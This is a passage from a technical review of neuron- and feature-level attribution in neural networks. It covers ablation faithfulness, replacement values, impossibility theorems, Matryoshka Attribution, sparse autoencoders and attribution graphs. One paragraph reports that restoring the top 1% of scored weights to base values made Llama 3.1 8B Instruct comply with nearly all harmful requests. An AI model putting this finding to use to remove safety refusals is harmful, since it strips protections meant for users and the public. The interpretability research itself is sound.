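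| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP was better in almost every comparison, and for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models it turned a nearly useless estimate into a good one. It also beat attribution patching on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, but its correlations there were much lower than in the smaller models. We cannot tell whether size or architecture caused the drop, because the researchers tested only one model of that size. They also compared whole layer outputs on one kind of sentence, so the correlations for single neurons may be different.

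### Selecting neurons in language models

Studies of language models mostly use these scores to pick a small set of neurons, which they then test by ablation. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that help six models answer questions about different cultures. They scored each neuron by activation times gradient, with the probability of the correct answer as the output feature.

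A neuron could score highly on such questions just because it responds to the multiple-choice format. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options without the question. They also excluded neurons that scored highly on a reading exercise where the answer was a country name from the text. This left fewer than 1% of all neurons. Setting these to zero reduced performance on cultural tests by up to 30%, but had much smaller effects on most general language tests. Zeroing random neurons did less damage. Yamamoto and colleagues had selected the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, but they also mattered for questions about education, family and holidays.

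Onami and colleagues used the same kind of score without subtracting a control task. They studied seven models and seven tasks, including law, medicine and mathematics, and zeroed the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores for each task. Accuracy on that task usually fell almost to zero. For instance, Gemma-3-12b-it's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 85.9% to 0.1%. When they zeroed random neurons instead, it was 77.2%.

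Zeroing neurons cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, from 78.8% to zero, although guessing would get about half the answers right. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, so the score is weak evidence about its knowledge of physics. In both Qwen models, zeroing the neurons for one task also severely hurt performance on nearly all the others. Onami and colleagues then excluded the neurons that ranked highly on all seven tasks, and report that zeroing the rest hurt performance only on the task they were selected for.

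The random controls were also unstable. Zeroing random neurons raised Gemma-3-12b-it's accuracy on a Chinese law test from 28.5% to 51.6% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on a Swiss law test from 35.0% to 9.8%. Changes this large make it hard to interpret any but the largest effects in these models.

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used relevance propagation to find neurons in LLaMA2-7B whose relevance was unusually concentrated in a few examples of one language, and set those neurons to zero. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons reduced accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37.2% to 22.3%, and on an English one from 45.8% to 35.2%. Le and Li conclude that the neurons favour one language without belonging to it exclusively. This describes the Vietnamese neurons well, but zeroing the English neurons reduced accuracy by about a quarter in both English and Vietnamese. Zeroing the Chinese neurons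 lowered accuracy in Chinese only from 34.7% to 33.1%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 31.7%.

Arora and colleagues selected neurons with RelP and tested them in the original model, without any frozen terms. On sentences testing subject-verb agreement, they set the other MLP neurons to their mean activations and found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten, and RelP generally found better sets of neurons.

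They also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used RelP to pick out 257 neurons, chose 23 of these by hand, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by various factors, rather than only ablating the group. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

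All of these tests examine only the neurons that the score selected. If the score misses an important neuron, as it does with saturation or cancellation, that neuron is never ablated and the error goes unnoticed. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching the highest-ranked components individually, then patching random subsets of the remaining ones and using the results to set a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

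## Testing whether an attribution is correct

A list of high-scoring neurons is a hypothesis about the network. Researchers test it by ablating the neurons on the list, or all the others, and measuring how the output feature changes. The result depends on which neurons they ablate together, what values they substitute, and what the scores are supposed to predict.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose someone claims that a set of neurons C produces an output feature. Let m(C) be the value of the feature when the experimenter ablates every neuron outside C, and m(rest) its value when the experimenter ablates only C. The intact network gives m(all), and ablating everything gives m(none). Two fractions then describe the set:

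faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

A set of neurons is sufficient if it produces the whole feature by itself (a faithfulness of 1) and necessary if the feature disappears without it (a completeness of 0). For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons that came close to both values.

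Both tests are needed, as the two-neuron examples show:

| Circuit | Redundant pair: faithfulness | Redundant pair: completeness | Necessary pair: faithfulness | Necessary pair: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron a is sufficient but not necessary in the redundant pair, because b can replace it, and necessary but not sufficient in the jointly necessary pair. In both cases, only the full pair passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity.

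The redundant pair is necessary as a set, although neither neuron is necessary on its own. Larger groups can behave the same way. Suppose ten neurons are all active, and the output is 1 whenever at least three of them are active and 0 otherwise. Ablating any seven has no effect because three remain, but ablating any eight changes the output to 0. An experimenter who ablated only single neurons, pairs or groups of six would conclude that none of the ten mattered.

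Faithfulness can also exceed 1, which means the circuit exaggerates the behaviour. In the earlier three-layer example, layer 2 added 3 to a logit and layer 3 subtracted 1. A circuit that leaves out layer 3 gives a logit of 3 instead of 2, so its faithfulness is 1.5.

### Choosing the replacement value

All of these numbers depend on what replaces the ablated activations. For the necessary pair, y = ab with both activations at 1, three reasonable choices give three different results:

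| Replacement | m(none) | Faithfulness of a alone | Faithfulness of b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of ½ for each | ¼ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Another input, where a = 1 and b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When ablated neurons take their values from the other input, b alone is fully sufficient because it is the only neuron that differs between the two inputs. Neuron a is left out even though the output depends on it. For the redundant pair, ablation to a mean of ½ has no effect, so m(all) equals m(none) and neither fraction is defined.

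The other input also determines which task the test measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. If the other input replaces a name with a random one, the test measures how the model chooses "Mary" over a random name, which is a different task from producing "Mary".

Ablation can also produce activations that never occur in normal use. If a neuron's activation is always between 2 and 4, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike anything in training, and the output may degrade sharply for that reason alone. Replacing the activation with its mean can also produce an unrealistic value, since a neuron that is always either 0 or 1 may have a mean of ½.

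Patching replaces a component's value with one from a real input, so each patched value is realistic on its own. This is a common argument for patching, and Mueller and colleagues adopt it for their benchmark. But the combination of values can still be unrealistic. If components a and b are always equal on real inputs, patching only one of them can create a state that no real input produces. Optimal ablation instead replaces a component's value with a learned constant, chosen to reduce the model's performance the least.

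*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in the ablation procedure often lead to significantly different faithfulness scores. A published score therefore means little unless the exact ablation method is stated with it.

The choice also affects which circuit a search finds. Mueller and colleagues used attribution patching to rank the connections between components of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They then compared the resulting circuits with the full model, using a measure on which 0 is a perfect match and random circuits score 0.75. Circuits found using values from paired sentences scored 0.03, while those found using means scored 0.29 and those found using learned constants scored 0.30.

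That comparison favours paired sentences, because the final test used them too. Mueller and colleagues also ran the search on a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check the ranking against the right answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, means scored 0.78, learned constants 0.77 and paired sentences 0.73. These differences are small and come from a single model, but they suggest that part of the advantage of paired sentences comes from using them in the test.

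### What the summing property cannot guarantee

Shapley values and integrated gradients have the summing property, which can make them seem more trustworthy than a plain gradient. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for one common use they can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

1. The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. This is the summing property.
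2. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score is the score it would get from its own function alone. Bilodeau and colleagues call this linearity.

Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, a widely used form of the Shapley value for inputs.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one input changes by at most δ. For example, a bank customer might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the chance of a loan. The user must choose between two candidate behaviours after seeing only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first candidate when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each refers to the worst case over all models that fit the candidate. The theorem states that

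specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin also gets a total of 1.

The result requires the input to vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline outside the δ range. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to match either candidate inside that range and a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

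Two models with a single input x illustrate the proof. Let the input's value be 1 and its baseline 0. The first model outputs x, and the second outputs 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any method with the summing property must give the input a score of 1 in both. Yet increasing x slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such a pair for any two local behaviours.

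The same reasoning applies to neurons if we treat one layer's activations as the inputs and the later layers as the model. Slightly increasing the activation of a neuron with a positive score may lower the output. In the example, the score still gives the correct effect of moving to the baseline, so this failure doesn't rule out every use of the score.

To test ordinary networks as well as the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these responses at close to chance level in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

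The theorem leaves several options open. A gradient answers the question correctly if the change is small enough, and all of these methods are reliable for linear models. Stronger knowledge about the model or its training might also help. The user can also run the model many times. For ten inputs to a model whose output cannot change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this would be infeasible for a layer of thousands of neurons. They generally advise defining the task precisely and then looking for a method that optimises it directly.

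### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, follow this advice. They define the task as ranking a model's components so that the top k preserve its behaviour, whatever k is. The method learns one score per component by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a budget k at random, from 1 to one less than the number of components.
2. Draw a pair of inputs that call for different answers.
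3. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
4. Run the model on the first input, but mix each component's activation with its activation on the second input. A mask value of 0.7 keeps 70% of the component's own activation.
5. Measure how well the model keeps its original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

The mask value of component i is

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

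where sᵢ is its score, σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and c is a constant that makes the values add up to k. With four components, the masks might look like this:

| Budget k | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score −1 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Every value rises with the budget, so every component of a small circuit is also in the larger ones. The name refers to this nesting, which resembles that of Russian dolls. GAN Dissection's mask needed a penalty to keep it small, and other mask methods need a new training run for each circuit size. Training with a random budget requires no penalty and produces a single ranking for all sizes at once.

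Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method. The method produces only an ordering, and adding a constant to every score does not change it, so the scores need not sum to a fixed total. More importantly, the user chooses the loss, so the method optimises the task the user cares about. The method is still related to older ones, because after one step of simple gradient descent the expected scores equal a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can move the scores away from this form.

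This is a good reply, but escaping the theorem does not guarantee a correct answer. The loss measures how well a set of components preserves the behaviour, not how the output responds to a small change in one of them. The ranking also doesn't divide credit. Suppose y = min(1, a + b) + d/2, with all three neurons at 1 and a replacement value of zero. The best single neuron to keep is a or b. If the ranking starts with a, d should come next, because b adds nothing once a is present. The interchangeable neurons a and b then end up at the top and bottom of the list.

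### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Arora and colleagues tested their method on the benchmark that Mueller and colleagues built to compare attribution methods under the same conditions. It has four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: completing the sentence about Mary and John, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The benchmark leaves out combinations where the model cannot do the task.

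Every input has a fixed partner for patching. Developers search for circuits on training data and check them on a public test set, and the organisers then score submissions on a private one. For the Mary and John task, the private set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

A submission provides circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections between components. The benchmark measures the faithfulness f of each circuit and combines the results in two ways:

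CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the share of connections in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher, and so better, when a method finds components that help the behaviour. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is closer to its best value, 0, when the circuit matches the model, including components that work against the behaviour. The earlier circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 would therefore raise CPR but worsen CMD.

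In the original comparison, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps performed best overall. Patching each connection separately gives exact individual effects, but it did not always produce better circuits. On the Mary and John task, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.49 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, while averaging gradients gave 0.02 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because the separate effects of connections may not predict their joint effect.

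Matryoshka Attribution reached an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 45.9% to 343.0%.

Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in this metric. First, the gap between two logits has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can offset poor faithfulness at others. Second, most of the ten sizes are small, but the metric weights each interval by its width. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections make up less than 1% of the range, while half of the range lies between 50% and 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows to include the whole model.

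The first flaw affects how to interpret the record score of 5.6. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that, on average, the circuits move the logit gap 5.6 times as far from its fully ablated value as the complete model does. The method is evidently very good at what CPR measures, which is finding components that promote the right answer and leaving out those that oppose it, but its circuits are not close copies of the model.

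Arora and colleagues therefore propose another metric, compactness, which measures how often a circuit still scores the right answer above the alternative and gives much more weight to small circuits. On this metric, their method either beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the type of component. If the method draws small budgets more often, it comes out ahead, but its CPR gets worse. Its lead is much clearer on CPR than on compactness, which better reflects small circuits.

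### Several circuits can pass the same test

A perfect score does not show that a circuit is the only one that would achieve it. In the example where any three of ten neurons are enough, 120 different sets of three are sufficient. None of these sets is also necessary, but 45 different sets of eight pass both tests.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in trained networks. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit by running each one with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

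They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates together reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

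The circuit count relies on a fairly weak test, because a circuit passed if it gave the right answers by itself, whether or not it was necessary. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. In Yavuz's language models, two separate groups of neurons could often change the same answer, which suggests that the problem does not disappear entirely.

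Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the explanation. Any circuit that works is enough for predicting or controlling the output, but finding out how the network computes the answer requires further evidence. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring a causal reason for every component left out, and testing explanations against several criteria at once.

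### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also change the output in the expected way through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with three hidden neurons. For an input x, their activations are x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output equals x, and the third neuron carries all the information. The first neuron has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always zero.

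Now suppose we patch from an input of 3 into an input of 1, changing the activations only along one direction, an equal mixture of the first two neurons. Between the two inputs, the first neuron's activation differs by 2 and the second's by 0, and the patch spreads this difference over both neurons. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as we would expect if the direction represented the input. But the effect comes entirely from the second neuron, which is never active in normal use, and patching both neurons completely would not have changed the output.

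Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. On the Mary and John task, they used optimisation to search an MLP layer for a direction that represents the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer's activations have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in these dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

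They also describe a successful case. A direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the same correction. This correction is more informative than comparing a direction with its whole layer because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, the successful direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (123.6%). The paper adds that patching along a direction never changes the activations by more than the real difference between the two inputs, so the problem can't be detected by looking for unusually large activations.

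In a published reply, developers of the search method argued that such a direction is still useful if it predicts and controls the output. That is a reasonable standard for steering a model, but meeting it does not show that the model itself uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction in their toy network depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two pathways. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

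### Controls for a sound claim

A claim about a set of neurons needs a comparison with random sets of the same size, as in GAN Dissection, ideally from the same layers. The comparison shows what score to expect by chance. On the benchmark, the chance score for CPR is about 0.25, not zero. One random set is too few, because Onami and colleagues found that random ablations can have large and erratic effects. Mueller and colleagues average over three random sets.

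The test should also use inputs that played no part in selecting the neurons. In their agreement study, Arora and colleagues selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. New sentences with the same template are a fairly easy test, and a related task is a harder one. The Matryoshka rankings passed some tests on related tasks. For example, they transferred well between subtraction, addition and calculations with months.

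Finally, the experimenter should measure outputs that the neurons are not supposed to affect, because two attributions can look almost equally good on the target behavior but differ in their side effects. In another experiment, *Matryoshka Attribution* compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base version, from before instruction training, to find the weights that make the Instruct model refuse harmful requests. Restoring the 1% of weights with the highest scores to their base values raised compliance with harmful requests on a separate benchmark from 27.1 to 99.3, while the model's score for following instructions fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. Restoring a different 1%, chosen by a gradient-based method, raised compliance almost as much, to 95.8, but reduced the instruction score to 47.5.

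## Choosing between neurons and learned features

The methods described so far score a network's own neurons. If a neuron is polysemantic, even a correct score can be hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of new units, called features, and attribute the output to those. Each feature should have a single meaning. These learned features are patterns inside the network, unlike output features such as the number of tree pixels.

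### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in a layer's activations x and tries to reconstruct them from a few learned features:

z = select(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂z + b₂

The first step gives every feature a score. The selection rule keeps some of these scores as coefficients z and sets the others to zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, the pattern of activations that the feature represents. Training brings x′ as close to x as possible while keeping most coefficients at zero.

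For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the SAE has two features, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Each feature's score is the dot product of its direction and the activations, and only the feature with the larger score stays active. Activations of 3 and 4 give scores of 5 and 3, so only the first feature is active, and its coefficient of 5 reconstructs the activations exactly. Activations of 2 and 0 give scores of 1.2 and 2, so only the second feature is active. The first neuron is active in both cases, but each feature is active in only one.

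Real SAEs usually have many more features than the layer has entries. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied public SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70M. These SAEs have 32,768 features and keep the 16 with the highest scores at each position in the text, a rule called TopK. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps each score above its feature's own threshold.

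An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but not the computation that leads from one point to the next. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, again using only a few active features. It can therefore replace the layer, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in another.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in such a transcoder takes its input from the residual stream at a single layer, but it helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoders had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

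They then replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder. On half of the test prompts, the most likely next token stayed the same. To exclude easy cases, they used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To explain the original model's output on a particular prompt, they add two corrections. They put back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as a fixed error term, and they freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

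A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

Here aₛ is the activation of the earlier feature s, and w is the sum of the weights along all direct paths from s to the later feature t. A feature's score before selection is the sum of its incoming links. For example, if one earlier feature has activation 2 and weight 1.5, another has activation 1 and weight −0.5, and the error terms contribute 0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. An attribution graph consists of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms, the output logits and the links between them.

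For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. Each runs from one of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its first letter in the right position, then to a feature for "DAG" and finally to the output. The complete graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. The pruning method of Ameisen and colleagues typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

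They argue for learned features because neurons often mix unrelated concepts, probably due to superposition, and this mixing has been a major obstacle to understanding language models. Learned features often match concepts that people recognise, and the links between them give attribution a precise meaning. They accept that the same procedure would also produce useful insights with plain neurons, but think the added clarity justifies training a transcoder.

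As with RelP, freezing the attention weights hides why the model moved information from one word to another. "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect is on attention. The corrected model may also reach the original model's output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing features inside the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. These mostly agreed in direction, with some deviations.

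### Errors and unstable features

The fixed error terms are a weakness of the method because they have no incoming links. When part of the output traces back to an error term, the explanation stops there. The errors can be substantial. The public TopK SAEs that Li tested left 6% to 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a pair of ReLU SAEs left 17% and 22%.

Arora and colleagues object that learned features can also become polysemantic, through splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In absorption, a general feature stays off when a more specific one covers the same case. A feature for dogs, for example, might be inactive on pictures of poodles because the SAE also has a poodle feature. Ablating the dog feature would then have no effect on those pictures, and its attribution score would depend on which other features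 the SAE learned.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide to the field, adds that different teams produced different maps of the same model. A feature labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

### What happens near the cutoff

Li's main experiment tested how well attribution graphs predict the effect of removing a feature. He zeroed one feature at a time and compared the predicted and actual changes in the next layer's SAE coefficients. The standard graph assumes that the same features stay active in that SAE after the intervention.

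That assumption can fail badly even when the scores barely change. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.9 and raises the third to 3, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's coefficient drops from 3 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 3. The standard graph predicts only that the second feature's coefficient will fall to 2.9.

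Li defines a feature's margin as the distance between its score and the point where its selection changes. His alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then applies the selection rule again. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers, zeroing one feature changed which features the later SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in the coefficients.

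For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739 and the margin graph 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. With ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients do not jump at the cutoff, the standard graph's error was 0.075. Rerunning the model gives the exact answer and was faster for the number of interventions that practical use would involve here. On one data-centre GPU, rerunning the model for 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3.

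The margin graph predicted the coefficients better than the standard graph but predicted the output worse. On subject-verb agreement, Li put each graph's predicted coefficients back into the model and measured the change in the gap between the right and wrong verbs' logits. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237.

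This is probably because replacing one feature with another changes the SAE's description much more than it changes the model's activations. The features that entered or left typically implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one. In the model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's test kept that error fixed. The selection rule may therefore produce many of the jumps without any comparable change in the network. This output test covered one task and one pair of SAEs in a very small model. Li did not test JumpReLU, which also has a cutoff and is the rule that Ameisen and colleagues use.

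Li also trained SAEs on the same model from six random starting points and tried to translate the attribution graph of one run into the features of another. Matching each feature to at most one counterpart recovered 22% of the graph, while allowing each to match a combination of several recovered 57%. The runs had therefore found some of the same structure but divided it into different features.

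The selection rule made the runs look more different than they were. For the features active in one run, the translation recovered 85% of the graph using all the other run's features, but only 47% using just those active in the other run. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of that drop. An explanation that names only the active features can therefore change with the random seed, even when much of the underlying information is the same.

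### Neurons before the down-projection

Neurons have no reconstruction error and do not depend on a second training run. But earlier comparisons found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of learned features. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this difference to those comparisons measuring the MLP layer at the wrong point.

An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations h, then mixes them into a shorter list in a step called the down-projection and adds that list to the residual stream. The earlier comparisons treated the entries of this shorter list as the neurons.

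Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations h₁ and h₂, and its down-projection produces h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. If only the first neuron is active, with an activation of 1, both outputs are 1. A circuit then needs one unit if it is made of neurons, but two if it is made of outputs. Keeping only the first output would give later layers 1 and 0, the same values they would get if both neurons had an activation of 0.5.

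The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages useful patterns to line up with individual neurons. The layer's final outputs have no such property, because one could mix them differently and adjust the later weights to compensate without changing the layer's effect on the model.

Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller when they used the activations before the down-projection instead of the outputs after it. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. RelP, the relevance-based method described earlier, closed the remaining gap with a circuit of about 200 neurons, even though the researchers had let the SAE circuits include the reconstruction error.

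This shows that a neuron circuit can be as small as an SAE circuit for one grammatical task, but not that a person can understand it as easily. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons to read easily. They also needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness when they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons.

They also found a circuit for a more complicated behaviour, naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its six groups of neurons matched the steps that the companion study to *Circuit Tracing* had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made Llama name the capital of another state. It is encouraging that two methods found similar steps in two models, although the researchers had chosen the question because of the earlier result.

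The individual neurons don't all fit their group names neatly. An automatic description of one "Dallas" neuron refers mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons apparently promotes or responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues also chose this set by hand because the neurons' descriptions were particularly meaningful. The many neurons they left out may be harder to interpret, and some could be important for the answer.

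### The claim that most neurons have one meaning

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a broader case for neurons in an essay published in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes his reinterpretation of a well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, and researchers had long treated it as evidence that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata argues that it detects the pointed, V-shaped outlines that cat faces and car fronts share. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

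In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. An automated project he worked on in 2023 interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

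In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two figures come from different models. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis.

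Even if an InceptionV1 neuron detects pointed outlines, ablating it could affect the recognition of both cats and cars. Knowing what the neuron detects makes its attribution score easier to understand, but researchers still need to measure its effect on each output separately.

Later work at Goodfire provides more evidence. Shilov and colleagues cite a study that found sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where short descriptions of neurons predicted when they would be strongly active. They also cite a study that found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition, both for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

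### Searching ten million prompts for groups of neurons

Most of these studies start with a task that a person has chosen. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of neurons without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. Their procedure for Llama-3.1-8B has four steps:

1. On each of ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text, score every MLP neuron at the last position by the absolute value of activation times gradient. The output feature is the log probability of the model's preferred next token. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
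2. Connect two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups of up to 128 neurons. Repeat this at six levels of detail, because behaviours differ in how many neurons they need.
4. Test the groups on ten million other prompts by setting neurons to zero.

To check the first step, they applied the same score to the addition neurons mentioned above. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 61% of the known neurons for ordinary sums and 93% of those for weekdays.

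The tests in step 4 measure how far an ablation changes the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the original probability of token w, q(w) is its probability after the ablation, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means that it fell to 50%.

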